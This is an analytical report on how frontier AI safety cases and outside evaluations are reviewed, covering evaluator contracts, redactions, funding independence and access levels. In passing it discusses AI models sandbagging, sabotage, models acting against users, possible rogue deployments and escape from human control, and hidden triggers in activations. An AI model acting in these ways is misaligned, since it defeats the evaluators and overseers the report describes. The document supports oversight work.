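One of the gaps Barrett and colleagues list in DeepMind's safety case is the lack of proof that the model hadn't sandbagged. No developer can prove this today. If reviewers count every such doubt against a safety case, none will pass, and developers will learn to ignore their critics.

Under one possible rule, from the Assurance 2.0 method that Barrett and colleagues used, an argument survives when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can remain if someone has assessed them, disclosed them and accepted the risk. This is the right aim, but people will disagree about which doubts are credible, and neither the developer nor the critic should settle those disagreements.

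Assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case might help. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that later work add probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) does this for both claims and defeaters. A regulator could then require, say, 90% confidence in the top claim.

Confidence in a safety case can be much lower than confidence in each of its claims. Suppose a case has eight claims that must all hold, and experts give each one a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight hold is about 66%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how far the same mistake would undermine several claims at once. A regulator that requires 90% confidence therefore can't determine from the separate estimates whether the case passes. The combined figure also leaves out any danger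 that nobody thought to list, which was the problem with the Nimrod safety case. And it measures confidence in the argument, so a low figure doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous.

The same paper recommends getting the estimates through the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This limits the influence of the most outspoken experts. The method suits questions that no test can answer, such as whether a company's executives would take a profitable model offline within a day of learning that it was unsafe.

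The paper also tries the method with copies of a language model in place of human experts, and adjusts a setting to make their answers vary more. The copies seem a poor replacement because they are likely to share the same blind spots, and random variation in their answers doesn't make their judgments independent.

People who have tried to quantify real safety cases have been wary of the numbers. Barrett and colleagues published only verbal grades such as "weak confirmation", because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that it didn't understand the routes to sabotage well enough to agree on a precise estimate.

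Bowman and colleagues called Anthropic's report a risk report, not a safety case, because they weren't claiming to have reached a level of risk set in advance. That was candid, but without any standard for the report to meet, no objection could show that it had failed.

A workable rule would count a defeater only if the critic names the step it attacks, explains how the threshold decision would change if that step failed, and says what evidence would answer it. "Retrain the model on these tasks, and if its score jumps I will treat the original result as unreliable" would qualify, but "You can't prove the model isn't sandbagging" would not. If the critic can't name the evidence because the developer has disclosed too little, the developer should have to disclose more before it can treat the doubt as answered. Someone who works for neither side should decide whether an answer is good enough.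 Expert estimates are most useful for the doubts that remain, and the decision-maker should publish those doubts along with the estimates.

Time is the other limit. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round, and a developer may want to release a model within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra. But they spent much of that time reconstructing things DeepMind hadn't published, such as a description of the system and the ways it could cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for what was missing. A critic who reviews successive models from the same developer would also save time, since much of each new argument repeats the last.

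## Contract terms on confidentiality, publication and redaction

An outside review of an unreleased model usually begins with a confidentiality agreement, because the evaluator needs material that the developer keeps private. The agreement also determines who controls the published report. For example, when a developer answers a critic's objection in private, readers learn of the answer only if the critic's contract allows it. Terms that require facts to be left out make a report less useful, and terms that also keep the omission secret are worse, because readers can't allow for gaps they don't know about.

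### What counts as confidential

In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. In these excerpts, confidential information covered anything a tester learned about the company's products, research or finances, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract.

One part of the definition is particularly awkward for checking rule-out claims. It made the outputs of "non-public models" confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using them. A model counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released that version by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests both the launch version of a model and a version trained not to refuse, the clause stops covering the launch version's results once that version is released. The results from the other version are better evidence for a rule-out claim, but they stay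 confidential under this clause unless OpenAI releases that version, which it has good reason never to do.

Testers could use their work for non-commercial research, but had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said this was to protect confidential information and check facts. Checking facts doesn't require a power of approval, because a developer can point out a mistake and a competent evaluator will correct it. The power could also let the developer block a sentence that was accurate but embarrassing. It has not prevented all publication, since OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the testing company Irregular as examples of work published after its review.

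Keeping the contract itself secret is harder to defend. If readers don't know that a developer had to approve a report, they will trust it more than they should. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts. Its contracts exempt information from confidentiality if it becomes public through no fault of the tester, so testers can presumably now discuss the published terms.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different template, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial findings about the generally available version without approval. Information released after two years comes too late to help anyone decide whether a current model is safe, but it could help researchers find out how often developers' past claims were right.

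The same excerpt allows a tester to make disclosures required by a law or court order, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Neither template, as published, has an exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

### Vetoes and silent exits

Anthropic could block publication of METR's review of the company's February 2026 claims about automated research because the two organizations were still piloting the review process. METR explained in an appendix that a mutual nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic examine the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic did not block or redact anything, and METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, 11 days after sending Anthropic the final text.

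The agreement also made a veto easier to detect. METR could say throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so if its review had never appeared, people would have asked why. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions.

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews, 30 of them unfavourable, and developers block publication of 15 of those. The public sees 85 reviews, of which 15, or about 18%, are unfavourable. Even if every published review is honest, together they make the industry look better than it is. If the evaluators announced all 100 reviews at the start, readers would know that 15 were missing and could suspect the reason.

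A veto can also affect a review even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may soften a criticism to get the rest published. In its May review, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so any softening must have been limited. METR wants future agreements to let the developer control only redactions.

The four companies in METR's pilot had no veto over the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

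The pilot let companies leave silently, which was a problem because METR wrote each company's private report before that option expired. A company could apparently read METR's criticisms and then withdraw without public notice.

METR's two main conclusions were that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment and that they couldn't make one highly robust. If a company with worse problems had left, the first conclusion would be more justified, but the second might not apply to that company.

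METR's own secrecy rules make it unlikely that outsiders would hear about a departure informally. As METR described the rules in February 2026, staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer it belongs to. METR also warns staff that confirming it doesn't have access to something can reveal information. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers, and should avoid sweeping comparisons between them except in official statements. These precautions give developers good reason to share secrets with METR, but they also leave the public almost entirely dependent on METR's formal reports.

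METR noted a company's redaction only if METR judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without readers being told.

Letting companies leave without public notice was a reasonable concession for a first attempt, since they had no obligation to take part. In later rounds, METR could name the participants at the start and still let them leave. Any exit would then be public, so a company would have to consider whether leaving would be more embarrassing than staying.

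### The agreements of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the main published agreements gave developers a right to redact instead of a right to approve. The table compares their terms with earlier ones.

| Agreement | What the developer controlled | What the evaluator could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Written approval before publication, with exceptions in one template | Nothing about the contract without permission |
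| METR's May review of Anthropic's claims | A general veto and redactions | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| METR's four-company pilot | Redaction of a company's own private information, and a silent exit | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant, but not departures |
| METR's November study of Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
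| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, and a say over the use of staff interviews | How redactions and other limits affected the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information | What access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that mattered |

The October agreement that placed METR staff inside Anthropic also gives Anthropic no veto, according to Boero. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. That sounds narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information" in METR's November study, but only METR's future reports will show how narrow it is in practice.

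These terms don't apply to everyone who reviews Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI lets its four embedded assessors publish independently, but can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo plans two public reports covering its four claims about subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

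That last rule is useful but difficult to enforce. An unfavourable finding about a company's internal systems will nearly always contain something confidential, so the company can usually cite confidentiality as its reason for redacting it. Apollo's right to explain how each redaction affected its conclusions is probably the stronger protection.

Apollo can't publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is unusual, but there is a reasonable case for it. An employee may misremember or know about only one part of the company, and an attestation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a warning during training, and no written record exists. If OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had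 declined and how this limited the conclusions.

The agreements with METR and Goodfire differ mainly in scope. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. If an evaluator misses a problem because the scope is too narrow, the problem stays out of the public report just as if it had been redacted.

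Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it soon needed. On 4 December, 18 days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

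If the contract's terms had been secret, Apollo might have had to deliver a vague report in March without explaining why it was vague. Because the terms are public, readers can interpret the final reports properly. If Apollo finds no subversion, they should ask whether it had enough access to find any.

### The November redactions

METR's November study of Anthropic is the clearest test so far of giving a developer the right to redact a report but not to veto it. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

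METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the withheld material was hard to describe without revealing confidential information. In its companion review of the August risk report, METR wrote that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

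Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than companies usually have for secrecy. The study was about how fast a company can improve its models by using AI, so a detailed account of the evidence could help rivals improve theirs the same way. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing that account could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But the same details are commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a given redaction for safety or for commercial reasons.

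The main argument for publishing the evidence is that nobody yet knows how to judge this kind of evidence reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before METR's study, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because other auditors would apply much the same rules. METR's staff disagreed among themselves even with access to the redacted evidence. Outsiders with the same access might also have disagreed with METR, or found a better interpretation.

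Anthropic had also said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of building its models, though it warned that details about computing power and training could be commercially sensitive. What readers received in November fell short of that standard because it included the conclusions but only the less informative part of the evidence.

Readers who can't see the evidence Anthropic redacted can still infer a fair amount. METR used that evidence in its overall judgment of the pace, which was close to its main published measurement. These readers would therefore reach a similar central estimate, but with less reason to be confident in it.

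Readers have to trust METR much more about the cause. Brinsa notes that outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to compare AI's contribution with other explanations, such as hiring. The cause is one of the threshold's two conditions, so it is a large part of the decision.

The redactions may also have skewed the public evidence. A research method that worked well is more useful to rivals than one that failed, so Anthropic had more reason to redact it. If Anthropic followed its stated rule, the remaining evidence could make the acceleration look smaller than it was. This is only a guess, but METR could test it by stating whether each redacted item had raised or lowered its estimate, which would reveal very little about Anthropic's methods.

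### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who take a greater risk than the evaluators when they share information. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI had accused the researchers of violating its rules on handling such information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they worked on safety and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers have denied the accusation.

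The public accounts don't establish whether anyone leaked a trade secret, raised a safety concern or did neither. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and developers would give evaluators much less access if employees could decide what to pass on. But the dismissals came less than three weeks after Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. An OpenAI employee with an awkward fact to report could reasonably conclude that it was safest to say nothing.

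OpenAI's later rule about attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it governs what Apollo can publish, not how the company treats the person who spoke. An agreement could list the subjects staff may discuss with an evaluator and bar the company from punishing anyone for discussing them in good faith. It should also protect employees who volunteer relevant information the evaluator didn't ask for, since evaluators often don't know what to ask.

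### The minimum conditions letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026 calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and the freedom to describe their access and the terms of their work. It also calls on companies to limit nondisclosure agreements and let evaluators speak to company boards without management filtering the message. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluation organisations.

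Under the letter's conditions, companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process would have a time limit.

The autumn agreements meet some of these conditions. METR and Apollo control their own conclusions and can discuss important limits on their evidence. Apollo's interview rule falls short because it can keep a fact out of a report even when no critical interest is at stake. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from the November study was also broader than the letter would allow.

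Yet the letter might not have changed much in November, because most of what Anthropic wanted to hide could probably count as critical intellectual property, and the letter doesn't specify who decides what does. It would have helped more if it had guaranteed METR access to Anthropic's board, because METR could then have shown the directors the full evidence even though it couldn't show the public.

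The letter offers the AEF-1 standard as one example of how to codify such conditions. It cites METR's four-company report, along with work by Transluce and SecureBio, as early adoption of the standard. But METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw without readers knowing, so if the pilot met AEF-1 in full, the standard allows this too. The letter calls for transparency about the terms of an evaluation but doesn't explicitly require evaluators to report a withdrawal.

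It also leaves a gap around termination, because the protections it asks for against lawsuits and lost funding would not help an evaluator whose building access was revoked. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have announced lengths, so people would probably notice if one ended early. An open-ended arrangement needs a stronger rule. If either side ends the work, the evaluator should be free to say who ended it and when, and to publish its findings up to then after the usual redactions.

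### Which secrets need which terms

Developers have several good reasons for secrecy, and most of them require only a narrow restriction:

- **Dangerous instructions.** If an evaluator finds a way to make a model explain how to produce a weapon, the method should stay secret for as long as it could work. The evaluator can still publish how often it succeeded and how much effort it took.
- **Unrepaired security flaws.** The developer needs time to fix these, so a delay is better than a permanent redaction. It should have a fixed end date, like the usual limit of 30 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice, or a slow repair could bury the finding.
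- **Unreleased products.** A codename hides a product's identity, and a delay until release protects the announcement. Neither should hold up a warning about a model that staff are already using inside the company.
- **Customers' data.** Evaluators can often do without it, and the letter's signatories accept an exception to protect it.
- **Factual mistakes.** A week to comment on the draft, as in METR's pilot, gives a company a chance to correct errors without giving it control over the report.

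None of these reasons requires a general veto, a secret contract or a silent exit.

Commercial secrets about training are harder to handle because they may be the evidence. Reporting ratios instead of the underlying figures can help, as when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without publishing how much computing power the company used. A redaction could also expire once the technique is widely known, much as OpenAI's older template ended most confidentiality after two years.

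When even a ratio would reveal too much, the easiest remedy is to let more people see the full evidence. If Anthropic embedded several evaluators, as the letter recommends, a second organisation could read the redacted parts of METR's study and announce only whether it agreed with METR about the pace and the cause. Its agreement would give readers better grounds for trusting the conclusion, without showing rivals how Anthropic trains its models.

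Someone also has to decide whether a proposed redaction is justified. In METR's November study, Anthropic had that power over anything that wasn't already public. AI developers could instead leave the decision to an outsider bound by the same confidentiality rules as the evaluator, much as the FDA, rather than the drug company, rules on trade secrets in committee papers. The outsider would read the disputed passage, ask what harm publication would do, and allow only the smallest redaction that would prevent that harm.

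## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer that can choose a lenient reviewer has little need to redact the report. In many industries, the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to please it. There is good evidence that this affects what inspectors report, though it comes from factories and bond markets, not AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

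*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence, a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

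The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a new system with four parts:

- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, and did so at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

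Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

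"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented figures that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. The new system stopped most of this, but not all. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms joining.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear heavy penalties.

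### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system also got a randomly chosen auditor, a higher fee and the chance of a repeat visit. The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time.

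Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one of the changes they tested would have much effect alone. A well-paid auditor can still file a false report if nobody checks the readings, and auditors can still win business by being lenient as long as the plant chooses them. The experiment therefore does not show that payment alone determines the verdict.

Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, though without random assignment. The study compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. Since both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't be due to one of them having safer clients. But the result is only suggestive,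 because an agency might know its bigger clients better.

Credit ratings are the closer comparison with AI, because a rating is a judgment about the future and a few large agencies dominate the market. A large agency may be strict to protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues think that concentrated markets give better incentives, but that recent American history shows these incentives aren't enough without regulation.

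The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy. A second team could rerun an AI test or regrade its transcripts, but nobody can measure whether METR was right that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Without a correct answer to compare with, nobody can pay reviewers for accuracy. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while AI has only a handful of comparable evaluators. And Gujarat's plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, whereas an American developer can usually legally refuse an evaluator.

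### How evaluators get their money

METR charges nothing for its assessments and is funded mostly by donations from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and Pew, pooled charitable funds and individuals. It also receives money from Britain's AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. This public money makes METR a slightly less independent check on those two bodies, though it doesn't make METR dependent on developers.

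METR does accept a significant amount of free AI model use from the companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Free use during an evaluation is just the access it needs for testing, since there is no other way to test an unreleased model. Free use for METR's other work is closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, conceded in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

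Other organisations set different limits on the funding they accept. Epoch AI, whose capability index METR used to measure Anthropic's progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations. But Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses that the organisation also receives funding from large AI companies, including Google, and that it built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. A commercial testing firm may have nobody to charge except the developer or the developer's customers.

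METR refuses fees, but it still depends on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. Losing access could eventually reduce METR's funding too, since donors presumably support it partly for the reports that access makes possible.

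### Friends, spouses and shared beliefs

Financial rules don't cover personal ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That timing removes most of the concern, but a good disclosure rule would also cover relatives' appointments that are still under discussion.

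An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are right that these people have the skills. A former employee who still owns shares is a problem, but an easy one to fix. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all shares in the company to reduce any real or perceived conflict. Barnes had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when leaving OpenAI, but later received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

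An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after selling any shares in it. Barnes says that soaring pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. That pay also means that METR's staff could earn far more by leaving.

Shared funders are a subtler concern. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, projects that this could come to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients, but the founders built their careers in the same charitable network that pays for much AI safety research. METR's rule would exclude direct gifts from them while they work at Anthropic. The short version of the rule doesn't address employees' gifts to a pooled fund that then independently chooses to support METR.

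That network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. Some of the Trump administration's allies suspect evaluators of alarmism. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author also fears human extinction from AI, complains by contrast that evaluators belong to one social cluster and consistently avoid mentioning extinction. The complaint is overstated for METR, which openly warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems.

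METR's verdicts don't fit well with the view that it is alarmist or the view that it is captured by the developers it reviews. It agreed three times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it also wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A shared outlook probably influences what evaluators study more than what they conclude. METR exists to find out whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, so it is unlikely to discover that a developer's model is unusually helpful to fraudsters.

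### Pooled funds and public assignment

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Even the lower figure would have paid for two of METR's main lines of work in 2026.

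The cost is small for the developers, so the harder question is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, should start it and provide the first money. A compulsory levy would stop companies from withholding money after a bad report, but it wouldn't give assessors access, so companies would also have to promise access to whomever the fund selected.

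Assignment by a public body is closer to what worked in Gujarat. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove those with a conflict of interest, and draw one of the rest at random. If the list had only three or four names, the developer could often guess who would be drawn, but it could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract. The regulator would need legal power to require access, as the EU has, and staff to run the list. Without a separate list for each subject, the draw could assign a hacking specialist to a claim about biology. Officials shouldn't be able to choose the evaluator themselves when the government is in a dispute with the developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic.

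In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits from cleaner air and water at $7,300. An AI review would cost vastly more, and nobody can put a comparable figure on its benefits. The repeat visits would still be worth copying. If a second team reran a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, testing costs would rise by roughly a fifth, and the evaluator would know that careless work might be caught.

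### Rotation and bans on other business

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies must in Britain. But rotation does little if the company picks the replacement. Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors still falsified readings on a large scale.

Changing evaluators would also be expensive in AI. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's full-time work, even though METR already knew the company well. A newcomer would need longer and would miss things that METR noticed, such as the condition that disappeared from one of Anthropic's sabotage reports. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. An outgoing evaluator could also overlap with its successor for one review,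 though this would mean paying both.

A ban on other business with the developer addresses a different temptation, which is to go easy on the developer to keep that business. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie attribute its failure to act on signs of fraud to its fear of upsetting a valuable client. American law now restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit. In AI, a ban would force organisations such as Epoch AI to choose between doing commercial work for a developer and judging its threshold decisions. METR would have to pay for the model use it now gets free for its own research. Grants could cover this, but that would leave less money for hiring staff.

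Evaluators can also separate the people who negotiate with a developer from the people who write the verdict. Griffin and Tang (2011), which Duflo and colleagues also cite, found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. For an evaluator with a few dozen staff, the main drawback of this separation would be some inconvenience.

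### Reviewers who disagree about AI

None of these measures would make evaluators less alike in outlook, which would require bringing in different people. Curi mentions several candidates, including the consulting firm Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI argues that many existing evaluations neglect practical matters, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Such a firm would be harder to accuse of sharing effective altruism's beliefs, but it would have more reason to want developers' business.

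Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would certainly have the expertise and would not be inclined to be lenient. But it would also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, and developers are unlikely to show their most valuable secrets to a competitor.

A second evaluator roughly doubles the cost of a review, takes up more of the developer's time and lets more people see its secrets. Using two evaluators for every model would be too much, but it is reasonable when a developer claims that a model falls just short of a threshold. The two should differ in how dangerous they expect AI to be, because agreement between organisations with the same assumptions is weaker evidence. They should write down their verdicts before seeing each other's.

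## The access and skills needed to check each kind of claim

An independent reviewer can still miss a mistake if the developer withholds the evidence that would reveal it, or if nobody on the review team knows enough to recognise it. The access and skills a reviewer needs depend on the claim. Recomputing a test score requires different records and training from judging whether a laboratory exercise resembles making a weapon.

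### Access to the model, information and time

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves most of the details open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill them in in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, where they describe access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work.

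With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers. This access can include the model's written reasoning, a version trained not to refuse, copies saved at different points in training, and the ability to switch off safety filters. It lets the evaluator look for dangerous abilities and tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But nobody can try every prompt, so a low score may only mean that the evaluator didn't find one that brings out the ability.

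Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. The evaluator can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which makes some estimates more precise with fewer test runs. Further training is the most useful part for checking a claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

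White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The evaluator can also choose what any further training rewards. White-box access is the best way to look for abilities or motives that a model doesn't show in its answers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

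Information access covers the training data, the developer's deployment plans, its own test results, and its safeguards. At the minimal level, the developer only makes statements about its tests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. At the next level, the developer explains its methods and sample sizes. At the highest level, it provides full reports and transcripts, and only these would let METR check an assurance like OpenAI's.

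With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. With more time, they risk the developer changing the model while they are still testing an old version.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

| Access level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
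| AL1 | Black-box | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | More substantial | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, when the release depends on the result |

These levels describe what a reviewer receives. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

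The paper says developers can clearly achieve AL2 today. It also warns that one kind of access rarely replaces another. A full description of the training data won't reveal a hidden trigger that shows up only in the activations, and a reviewer with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of test records.

### Five checks and who can do them

Different inferences in Kane's chain from a score to a decision need different reviewers. The table splits extrapolation into two checks because a test can closely resemble a real task whose difficulty isn't what prevents an attacker from causing a disaster.

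| Check | What the reviewer needs | Expertise | Who is well placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the score right? | Transcripts, the grader's code, a record of refusals and failed runs | Statistics, software engineering | Almost anyone with the records |
| Did the testers bring out the model's full ability? | The model, a version that rarely refuses, tools, computing power, further training, several weeks | Model training, building AI agents | METR, government institutes |
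| Does the test represent the real task? | The questions, transcripts and human comparison scores | Biology or security, and test design | Specialists such as SecureBio, government institutes, expert committees |
| Would success at the real task lead to harm? | An account of likely attackers and what holds them back, sometimes including secrets | Biosecurity, weapons, intelligence | Cleared agencies, with uncleared specialists for much of biology |
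| Is the decision justified? | The threshold, safety margin, safeguards and unredacted reasoning | Risk analysis, law, public policy | Regulators, expert committees, adversarial reviewers |

Deeper access to the model helps mainly with the second check. An evaluator could read every activation and still not know at which step most people who try to make a weapon fail.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but was less sure than it wanted to be. It attributed its uncertainty partly to restrictions on information. It had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, which abilities they would need, and how those abilities would translate into real danger. An outside reviewer with white-box access would have had the same limited understanding.

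The evidence on biology also shows why a reviewer needs someone who knows the subject. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with expert users it was slightly less helpful and led to slightly more critical errors. Although a statistician could assess whether so small a difference might be chance, Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on whether the errors would really have stopped the work, which only a biologist could judge.

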